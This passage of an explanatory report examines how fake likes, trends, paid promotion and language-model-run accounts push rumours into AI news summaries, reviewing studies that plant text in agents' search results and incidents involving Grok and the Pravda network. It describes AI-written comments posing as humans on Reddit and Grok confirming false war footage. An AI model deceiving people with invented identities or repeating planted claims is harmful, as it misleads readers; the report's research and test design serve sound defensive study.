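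According to MIT News, the snowballing appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under "general news". A comment on breaking news, such as a cracked dam, might therefore get no such boost unless people began to treat the dam as a political scandal.

Reddit gave different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes there between September 2013 and January 2014 and checked the scores four days later:

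| What received the vote | Number in the experiment | Effect of one upvote | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Comments | 96,486 | No clear gain | Final score 37% lower |

Visibility probably explains the difference. The unnamed site sorted comments by time, so a fake vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. On Reddit, votes also move comments up and down the page, and by default readers saw only the top 200 in a thread. One downvote could push a new comment out of sight, where nobody would correct its score. A summarizer that reads the top of a Reddit thread may therefore be more vulnerable to people burying a correction than to people promoting a rumour.

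In absolute terms the gain was small. Upvoted posts averaged just over 32 points, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, so one fake vote brought in about three real ones. That average depends on a few very popular posts. Most posts finished with two points or fewer whatever the researchers did, but an upvote raised the slim chance of reaching 2,000 points by about a quarter. The researchers tested only one vote at a time, so their results don't show that 400 fake votes would bring in 1,200 real ones.

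Vice described a cruder test in which researchers ran dozens of fake accounts. They easily got posts to the front page of r/netsec, a Reddit forum about computer security. They had less success in r/worldnews, where far more people vote, but they still cut one post there from 70 points to 30. Reddit's old formula would predict the same pattern. The experiments show what fake votes can do, but they don't measure how common fake votes are.

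### How a false start attracts real people

Fake votes attract real ones by changing an item's vote count or its position on the page, while fake trends show a subject to people who would otherwise never have come across it.

*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) used the fake trends from Turkey and India to measure how the trending list affects posting. Normally it is hard to tell whether people are posting about a topic because it is trending or because something has happened, but no real event was behind these hashtags. The researchers removed the posts they knew to be part of each campaign, then looked for people who used the hashtag although nobody they followed had done so, since those people had probably found it on the trending list.

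Such posts rose by 60% to 130% when a hashtag began to trend, or about one extra post a minute, and the effect soon faded. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the method couldn't detect people who only liked or shared a post. Nor could it be used to count an account's followers as recruited by the trending list once that account, if it had millions of followers, had used the hashtag. Still, Schlessinger and colleagues concluded that the list had a modest effect on volume and mainly helped a campaign reach people outside its own circle.

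These results suggest that trending lists influence people less than their reputation implies. But where a platform summarizes whatever is trending, the dam rumour only has to reach the list to be summarized, even if no real users join in. Any who do join in add to the count even if they are objecting, as happened with the hashtag about Syrians.

### Romania's election in 2024

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign run largely on TikTok. Romanian intelligence documents, which the president declassified ten days later, described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. The documents also compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

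TikTok, however, told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, although it had removed fake accounts promoting him and other candidates. That statement became public in February 2026, when a US congressional committee published company documents.

The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the tax authority had traced the money behind one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival of Georgescu's. The influencers described an ideal president without naming one, and Georgescu's name appeared in many of the comments under their videos. The party said that someone had hijacked its campaign.

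There is good evidence of paid influencers and of some fake accounts. The size of the coordinated network and Russia's part in it are still disputed, and nobody has shown how many votes any of this changed. TikTok has the account data that could settle the size of the network, but it also had an interest in the answer, since the Commission was investigating it. The intelligence services published conclusions without the data needed to check them. The case is a poor basis for estimating how often fake popularity works, but it does illustrate how paid promotion, borrowed hashtags and genuine enthusiasm can become so mixed that even a government with two weeks can't separate them convincingly, let alone a summarizer with only minutes.

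### Accounts run by language models

The Turkish operators used gibberish and the Indian organisers used copies. An operator can avoid both traces by having a language model write 400 different, sensible posts about a cracked dam for very little money.

Readers may not notice that replies are manufactured. In an experiment revealed in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some accounts used invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user suggested that the comments came from an AI. The researchers decided not to publish after an outcry over consent. The experiment tested whether individual comments were persuasive, so it provides little evidence about whether such accounts could create a convincing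 crowd.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and a large group of colleagues warn about what existing technology makes possible. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write and adjust to how people respond. The article doesn't report how many swarms are operating.

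Most of the technical research shows only that manipulation methods work under test conditions. Wei and colleagues list many experiments in which models write false comments or control social bots. In some of the experiments, the attack consisted of moving real users' comments to a new place, which a check for machine-written text would not detect.

Digg, a link-sharing site similar to Reddit, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed the closure on an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined its voting, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside help, as Chowdhry reported in *Digg*. Spammers had arrived almost immediately, having noticed that links from Digg still carried weight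 with Google, according to Mezzell's statement quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails*.

A company closing a product has reason to blame outsiders, and Mezzell also admitted that Digg had failed to find a place among its established rivals. Digg hasn't published what share of its votes were fake or explained how it distinguished AI agents from simpler bots. But its account is plausible, and it suggests that a small site that ranks well in search results can become a target within hours. If an operator adds such a site to a summarizer's sources, its votes may be no cleaner than a large platform's, even though fewer people have heard of it.

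Automation alone does not prove manipulation. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) explains that bots are common on Reddit, where many of them moderate forums or post haikus, and that the site's community guidelines ask developers to put "bot" in the account's name. Many people also use language models to translate or tidy up their own writing. Because fluent text is now so easy to generate, the wording of a post is becoming weaker evidence than whether a group of accounts keeps appearing together, acts at the same moments and takes up the same unrelated causes.

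### Traces and innocent explanations

No trace in this table is proof by itself, and a real emergency can produce several of them at once. If the dam had really cracked, hundreds of people would post within minutes, many would paste the same official warning, and some would delete their posts once they knew more.

| Form | Visible traces | Innocent explanations | How common it is known to be |
|---|---|---|---|
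| Posts made and quickly deleted | A burst within a minute or two, mass deletion, and a trend with no earlier discussion | A sudden event; people withdrawing mistakes | 47.5% of Turkey's top five trends in summer 2019, and 9% to 35% in April 2023; unknown since |
| Volunteers posting supplied text | Repeated wording, a start exactly on the hour, and participants who share an affiliation | An open appeal by a union or charity; people copying an official warning | 75 confirmed hashtags around India's 2019 election, and hundreds more probable |
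| Fake votes | A jump in score without a similar rise in views or comments; the same accounts voting together, which only the platform can see | A link from a popular site; a small forum where a few votes stand out | Unknown; experiments measure the effect only |
| Brigaded replies | Many newcomers to a thread at once, often after a call to action elsewhere | A news story that affects one community; a thread that someone famous has shared | Unknown |
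| Undisclosed paid promotion | Unrelated influencers using the same hashtag and talking points | Labelled advertising; a popular format that people are copying | Documented in Romania in 2024, with the scale in dispute |
| Accounts run by language models | Varied wording but shared timing and targets; life stories that contradict one another | Labelled bots; people using AI to translate or edit | Unknown; Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts but gave no share |

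## Measuring how often a boosted claim reaches the written summary

Fake engagement can push a rumour to the top of a trending list without getting it into a summary, because the search may not return the posts that contain it or the model may leave it out. A tester can run the summarizer many times with the fake activity and many times without it, then compare how often the rumour appears in the summaries. Doing this on a live platform would spread a false story among real people. The results would also be hard to interpret, because users, moderators and the platform would keep changing the material between runs.

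### Testing without touching the live web

Testers avoid both problems by altering search results before the model reads them. In a Cornell Tech study of deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues wrote software that sits between an agent and its search service. The agent sends real queries and gets real Google results. If the results include a page the researchers have chosen, the software adds a sentence to the agent's copy of the text, leaving the public page unchanged. If the search doesn't return that page, the agent doesn't see the added sentence, so the method measures both how often planted text reaches the agent and what the agent does with it.

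The test in *SafeSearch* (2025) instead adds one invented, unreliable website to the genuine results of the agent's first search. Because every run includes the unreliable site, the test is an efficient way to study what happens after exposure, but it does not measure how likely exposure is.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) replaced the web with four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models couldn't answer from memory. It then put one false article at the top of the first page of results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search again and read any number of true articles. A false article in the top position can evidently do a lot of damage, but the researchers wrote each one to contradict the right answer and placed it there themselves, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

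None of these methods shows how fake engagement would change a live ranking. The Cornell Tech agents received real Google results, but the added text did not affect which pages Google returned or their order. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which used stored search results, acknowledges that its set-up leaves out changes in ranking and signals of freshness. Fake engagement would work through those mechanisms. An operator is better placed than an outside researcher to test this, because it can copy its posts and their like counts to a private system, change the counts, and run its own ranking code on the copy.

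### What the Cornell Tech study found

Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions in 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used GPT-4o-mini to write. The questions were about things like how to cancel Xfinity internet service, where to have brunch in Detroit, and which dating apps suit divorced men over 50. For each agent and topic, the researchers first ran the agent normally to find which page of user-generated content came up most often. They then took the short extract that the search service returned for that page and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. In other tests, they added text to three pages, or added a passage of about 130 words to the end of three full Reddit threads.

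| Agent | Where the text was | Exposure rate | Conditional mention rate | Mention rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page's extract | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | One page's extract | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | One page's extract | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages' extracts | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | Three pages' extracts | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
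| OmniThink | Three pages' extracts | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Co-STORM | Three full threads | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | Three full threads | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | Three full threads | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

With one page, exposure was 57–76%. The paper's abstract describes the next single-page figure, 38–51%, as the share of all reports that cited the planted text, but the introduction describes it as the share of exposed runs that mentioned the invented name. The results support the introduction. Across all runs, the single-page mention rate was 22–37%. The figures for three pages (42–62%) and full threads (30–53%) also count only exposed runs.

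The introduction also describes the passage in the full-thread test as at most 4% of the thread. According to the results, the 4% limit applied to its share of everything the agent retrieved in a run. A typical thread had about 1,000 words, so the passage made up roughly a tenth of the thread.

Mention rates varied widely by topic. STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance service in every exposed run, but never an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that another roadside service seems unremarkable in a discussion of alternatives, whereas an unknown coin looks suspicious. Most topics had only 11 questions, so each rate is based on few exposed runs.

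The figures don't transfer easily to other products. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose topics on which people seek advice from online communities. They couldn't intercept commercial agents' searches, but they counted the agents' citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure probably differs greatly between companies.

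The study planted text but didn't vary votes, likes or trends, which is its main limitation for this subject. The researchers put their text at the end of each page, the worst place for an attacker, and note that upvotes from bots could move it up. They didn't test how far upvotes would move the text or how much difference the higher position would make.

### Exposure and mention

The last column of the table is the product of the two before it:

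Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a summarizer retrieves the dam rumour in 60% of runs and repeats it in 45% of those. The mention rate is 0.6 × 0.45 = 27%.

Suppose that without the fake likes, the summarizer would have retrieved the rumour in only 10% of runs. The mention rate would then have been 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, or 4.5%. By raising exposure from 0.1 to 0.6, the likes made the claim six times as common in the summaries, even if they had no influence on the model that wrote them. A test that showed the model the rumour in every run would miss this effect, because the mention rate would be 45% with or without the likes.

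A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much exposure matters. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions about dietary and medical supplements and tried to make it recommend an invented compound. It did so in 46.5% of exposed runs, close to the 50.6% in their main study. But only 21.5% of runs were exposed, so the overall mention rate was 10%.

The conditional rate can fall when exposure rises. When the researchers planted text across a whole subreddit or similar section of a site instead of on one page, OmniThink's exposure rose from 57.4% to 86.4%, but its conditional mention rate fell from 37.8% to 23.1%. The overall rate fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0%.

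The formula also assumes that the claim can't reach the summary any other way. That held in the Cornell Tech study because the researchers had invented the names, which never appeared in a report without exposure. A rumour about a dam could also arrive through a worried resident or a careless news site. The tester then has to add a second term:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention | no exposure)

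Exposure depends heavily on the ranking method. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), adversarial pages reached 19% exposure under BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, and less when a language model did the ranking. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) used 90 days of answers from AI search engines and found that an engine's own retrieval explained much more of the variation in which pages it cited than the pages' features did. An operator therefore needs to save the exact text the model receives in each run to tell whether a rumour is missing from the summary because the model left it out or because the model never received it.

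### Whether popularity sways the model itself

If a summarizer passes like counts to the model, fake likes could also affect the summary after retrieval. The closest test of this used songs. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave 13 models the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each simulated listener picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. One group of listeners saw no recommendation counts, another saw the counts beside titles in random order, and a third saw the titles sorted by count.

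The researchers measured how far the counts shifted the recommendations with a standard formula:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations when counts were visible, q is its share when they were hidden, and the sum runs over the songs. D is zero if the counts made no difference. It was clearly above zero for every model, even when the songs were listed in random order, and sorting by count raised it further for 12 of the 13 models. When the list was sorted, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did.

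When the order was random, the shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, and when it was sorted, four times as large. That comparison is loose, because the people heard music and the models read lyrics. More capable models were generally less affected, with GPT-5 close to the human level, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be less affected still. A model that follows the crowd on which song to recommend, where there is no right answer, also might not do so on a factual question such as whether a dam has cracked.

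Shopping experiments allow a more exact estimate because the researchers could set each count themselves. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied the number of reviews, rating, price, labels and position of eight products. All three models they tested were more likely to choose products with more reviews. They estimated that doubling the reviews of a product that a model chose 10% of the time would raise that to 12.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 13.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.6% for GPT-4.1. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop had a much larger effect, raising the same 10% to between 19.9% and 42.6%. If platform endorsements have a similarly large effect in news, a note that a topic is trending might influence a model more than a like count does, but nobody seems to have tested this.

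Models may react to cues such as ratings and vote counts more strongly than people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), order, ratings, prices and nudges changed people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points and AI agents' choices by as much as 90. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) showed people a feed resembling Reddit's, with or without vote and comment counts, and found that the counts had no measurable effect on which posts they chose. But the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from 23% lower odds to 63% higher. Whether or not the counts affect people, an operator can't use human volunteers to predict how its model will respond.

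### Popular sources and repeated claims

News summaries often have to reconcile sources that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. They also generally favoured governments and newspapers over individuals.

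Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government over social media users, and repeating the text had far more effect than adding a second user. When two users each supplied a copy of the same table, every model favoured their version over the government's, and the preference shifted by 34 percentage points on average. When the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. Showing one user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points, even though no second source supported it.

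This matters for the dam because 400 accounts posting the same sentence would give the model hundreds of copies, while the water company might post its denial once. But the experiment had the models choose between set answers rather than write a summary. It also used fairly old models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

Telling a model that most people believe something can also affect its answer. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reworded such a statement to say that 0% of people preferred an answer. Most of the models tested changed their choices greatly, but Vicuna hardly did, perhaps because it responded to the phrase about people's beliefs and ignored the number. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that false claims about majority opinion lowered accuracy even in models that reason step by step.

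*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) suggests that a post's wording may matter as much as its popularity. In that study, adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a paragraph did little to make models side with it and sometimes made them less likely to. Using more of the question's words helped substantially. If a resident asks whether the dam has cracked, a post that says "the dam has cracked" matches the question better than an official notice about a routine inspection. The models tested are now very old, so the finding should not be relied on, but it is a reason to include differently worded denials in a test.

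### Tests closer to a news feed

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built simulated feeds around 1,090 rumours from six real events. The posts contained only true statements, selected and ordered to suggest the rumour. In one example, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people. The model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post said so.

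Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. Ordinary summaries would probably mention it less often, because the researchers asked the models directly whether the feed supported the rumour. They also varied the posts, not the votes. But the study shows that tests that count only explicit falsehoods can miss false claims inferred from true posts. True posts about a closed road, a rising river and an engineer's van could lead a summarizer to report that the dam has cracked, and a search of its sources for that claim would find nothing.

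Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, three times each. Within the threads it retrieved, the feature strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the original post. Votes could have helped comments into the answers, but the same pattern would appear if people upvote useful comments and the feature also selects useful comments. Only an experiment that assigns votes at random could separate the two explanations.

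### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have faked likes, votes or trends at random and traced the effect through retrieval to a written news summary. The studies above test parts of this process, and an operator could combine their methods to test its own system.

The test would start with a frozen copy of a feed containing the rumour, the water company's denial and a few hundred posts about other news. Every run would use the same text and change only the engagement. The summarizer would have no access to the live web, because a search would quickly show that the dam doesn't exist.

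Random assignment is essential. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, but its like counts came from the simulated users' own choices, so popular posts may have been more appealing from the start. The missing experiment would choose at random whether the rumour's posts get 0, 10 or 400 extra likes. The 10-like level is worth including because, with a logarithmic ranking formula, the first ten votes account for much of the increase in a post's score.

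To separate the two routes, the tester would decide independently whether the ranking uses the fake likes and whether the model sees them:

| | Model can't see the likes | Model can see the likes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ignores the likes | Baseline | Effect on the writing alone |
| Ranking uses the likes | Effect through retrieval alone | Both effects together |

A separate comparison would vary how many posts make the claim. It would compare one post with 400 likes to 400 posts with no likes, and exact copies to posts that make the claim in different words. Since trending lists count posts, the test should also include the step that chooses topics. A summarizer might reject the rumour whenever someone asks about it but still include the dam in a list of the day's main stories.

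The tester needs several stories, including some true ones. For example, a matching feed would cover a dam that really had cracked, with popular posts from residents appearing before any official statement. Before changing the ranking, the operator should know whether ignoring likes stops the summarizer from reporting real emergencies.

For each run, graders would record:

- whether the summary covered the dam at all;
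- whether it presented the crack as a fact, as unconfirmed or as false;
- how certain the wording was, and how early any doubt appeared;
- whom it gave as the source, and whether that source had actually said it.

The second item matters because Zhang and colleagues counted any appearance of the invented name. By that measure, a summary that debunked the dam rumour would count as a success for the attacker. Graders shouldn't be told which version of the feed a summary came from. If a language model does the grading, it should come from a different company than the model under test, as it did in the study by Shah and Ozgur. People should also check a sample of its decisions.

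A short pilot would show whether the outcome can vary. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), 12 simulated readers saw a comment about library opening hours whose starting score varied between conditions. All of them upvoted it every time, so the starting score couldn't have made any difference. A test with a rumour that the summarizer always or never repeats would be just as uninformative.

The tester should also use the same model version throughout and interleave trials from the different conditions. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row. The effect of a similar update halfway through a test could be mistaken for an effect of fake likes.

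### How many runs are enough

Suppose the tester wants to tell a mention rate of 10% without fake likes from a rate of 20% with them. The usual formula for the number of independent runs in each arm, meaning each version of the test, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per arm. Bigger effects need fewer runs, so detecting the rise from 4.5% to 27% in the dam example would take about 40 per arm.

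Runs about the same story are not fully independent, because some rumours are easier to believe than others. If different stories go into different arms, the tester has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per story and ρ measures how alike those runs are. With 20 runs per story and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each arm needs about 570 runs, spread over 29 stories. The tester can't make up for having too few stories by repeating them more often, because with the same ρ, ten stories never give more information than 100 independent runs.

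Running every story in both arms is more efficient, because an unusually believable rumour then raises both rates and its effect largely cancels out. The tester still needs a range of stories, since fake likes may help some rumours much more than others.

If the rumour appears in none of 200 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, if 10,000 residents each asked the summarizer for news, about 150 would read that the dam had cracked.

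## Judging the evidence from real cases

Because no published experiment traces faked engagement all the way to a news summary, people who argue about the danger usually point to incidents. An incident can show that a summarizer wrote something false, but seldom why. An auditor can grade each case by asking four questions:

1. Was there coordination?
2. Did it change what the system retrieved?
3. Did the summary change as a result?
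4. Could ordinary error explain what happened?

Registration records, shared scripts or data on which accounts act together can establish coordination, but the amount of text someone publishes is evidence only of effort. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. An auditor would still have to find out how much of that text reached a chatbot, and which parts.

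Judging a real case requires the search results the model received, or at least the sources it cited. Citations are an incomplete record of what the model found. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

To show that manipulation changed a summary, someone has to compare it with what the system would have written otherwise, and real cases almost never include that comparison. Suppose a summarizer reports that a dam has cracked, and 400 accounts turn out to have pushed the rumour. The summarizer might have reported the crack anyway after a single post from a worried resident.

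Models also make mistakes without anyone's help. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited. If an auditor knows how often a summarizer repeats false claims that nobody is pushing (r₀) and false claims that somebody is pushing (r₁), a simple formula gives the share of errors due to the pushing:

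share due to manipulation = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If the rates were 24% and 30%, manipulation would account for a fifth of the errors about pushed claims. The formula works only if the two sets of claims are otherwise equally easy to believe. Most chatbot audits measure only r₁.

### The Tel Aviv headline

On 4 April 2024, X promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", although Iran had not attacked. X had started rolling out a new version of its Explore page that day, with headlines and summaries written by Grok. It also showed the trending stories in the sidebar of its main page.

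The main evidence of a coordinated push is in Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). Mashable looked at the story's page while it was trending and concluded that the topic "appears" to have started trending because many blue-check accounts, which pay X for a subscription, suddenly pasted the same false text. Many of the posts that X displayed with the story came from these accounts and included an unverified video of explosions. France 24's *Musk’s X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) also attributes the trend to verified users, but it came out eight days later and may just repeat Mashable's account.

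The accounts that posted identical text may have been coordinated, but nobody has established that they were. Mashable didn't say how many accounts there were, when each one posted or who ran them. One operator with many accounts could have produced the identical posts, but so could many separate people who each copied a post that was doing well. They had a reason to copy it, because paying users could earn money from engagement. Some may also have believed the story, since Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week.

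There is better evidence that false posts shaped the headline. *Video claiming to show Iranian attack on Tel Aviv is from Ukraine*, by the European broadcasters' verification service EBU Spotlight, examined a clip captioned on X as an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv "with heavy missiles". The headline used the same odd phrase, which suggests that Grok took its wording from posts like this one. But EBU Spotlight says such videos began to appear on 5 April, the day after the headline. A time-zone difference might explain this, or the caption might have copied the headline.

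Mashable's headline says that Grok "made it up", but the article describes Grok summarizing false posts. These problems need different fixes. If a model invents events, its operator needs a better model or a check of each sentence against the sources. A faithful summary of a false rumour will pass that check, so the operator has to question whether the sources themselves are accurate. Human editors wrote the context for Twitter's trends until late 2022, when Musk laid them off.

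Neither Mashable nor France 24 mentions fake likes. The falsehood trended because of the number of posts, which is what the trending list counts. The case is good evidence that a popular falsehood can become an AI headline, but weak evidence of an organised attack.

### Grok during the wars with Iran

When Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, many X users asked Grok to check what they were seeing. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict over four days. One AI-generated video, which supposedly showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport, had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X attached a community note, a correction written by users, 31% of Grok's replies said the damage was real.

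Popularity is a poor explanation for these errors. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, when the video's view count could hardly have changed. It also said that the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, which contained neither. Another post, seen more than four million times, claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said that it couldn't verify this. Millions of views weren't enough to make Grok confirm that claim, though two posts can't rule out some average effect of popularity.

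A community note added to the video post had a clearer effect. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok went on to cite the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some replies still called the footage real.

A false claim can also become widespread enough to look well sourced. In the same month, a story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the story six days after it first appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. An automated X account run by Perplexity, an AI search company, cited "multiple credible reports". In six days, websites could easily have copied one another without anybody organising it.

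Grok made similar mistakes after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* collects examples, so it doesn't show how often Grok was wrong. In one example, Grok said that genuine footage of a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, came from a 2014 attack in Pakistan. Many people were sharing the true story, so Grok would have accepted it if it had been following the crowd. Grok also called a fake video of falling missiles real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked the same video to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question.

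RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that the company had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. He had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February 2026. If X is right, these accounts were coordinated, but that doesn't show whether Grok ever read their posts.

Even without manipulation, ordinary error would have produced many false answers. Users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times on the first day of the war, up from a daily average of 1.27 million. If only a tenth of those mentions were requests to check something, and Grok got 5% of them wrong, it would have given 9,000 false answers that day.

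### The Pravda network

The Pravda network uses about 150 websites to republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites are clearly coordinated. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

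Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month and that the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. Any influence the network has on AI therefore comes not from engagement but from its text and its search rankings, which Viginum says the operators try to improve.

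NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" that the network targets chatbots rather than human readers. Its evidence is mostly circumstantial. The network publishes a huge number of articles but has almost no audience. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that Russian propagandists had the idea, but Viginum ties the network to TigerWeb, not to Dougan. The network may instead publish so many articles to impress its funders, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

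NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the Pravda network's false claims, with three prompts for each claim, and got 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of them, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. The 33% doesn't measure Pravda's influence. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some answers that cited Pravda were debunking the claim. So at most 56 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim included such a link, although two of the chatbots don't cite sources at all. In a third of the prompts, NewsGuard also posed as someone trying to produce misinformation.

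*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results a month later. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support the claim. All 34 came from prompts about narrow claims, such as details about biological laboratories that appeared only in Pravda stories, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if the network had succeeded in "grooming" the models, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of prompts. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else, a situation known as a data void.

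Data voids convincingly explain when chatbots cite Pravda, but they don't explain why the Pravda pages exist, so they don't rule out manipulation. An operator who floods every topic will succeed mainly on topics that nobody else covers, whether or not that was the plan. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies stories regardless of what Western media cover. Lawfare treats some AI errors as unintended and others as caused by deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems, which seems more sensible than explaining them all the same way.

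*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a much larger study, supports the lower estimates for typical questions. GDI's study shows how bad the results can be when researchers deliberately look for data voids.

| Study | Questions | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, three prompts each | 450 from ten chatbots | 33% |
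| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | 416 from four chatbots | 5% |
| GDI, 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 128 from each of two models | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000, drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% |

These rates are compatible because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer also cast doubt on the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. The results also vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes.

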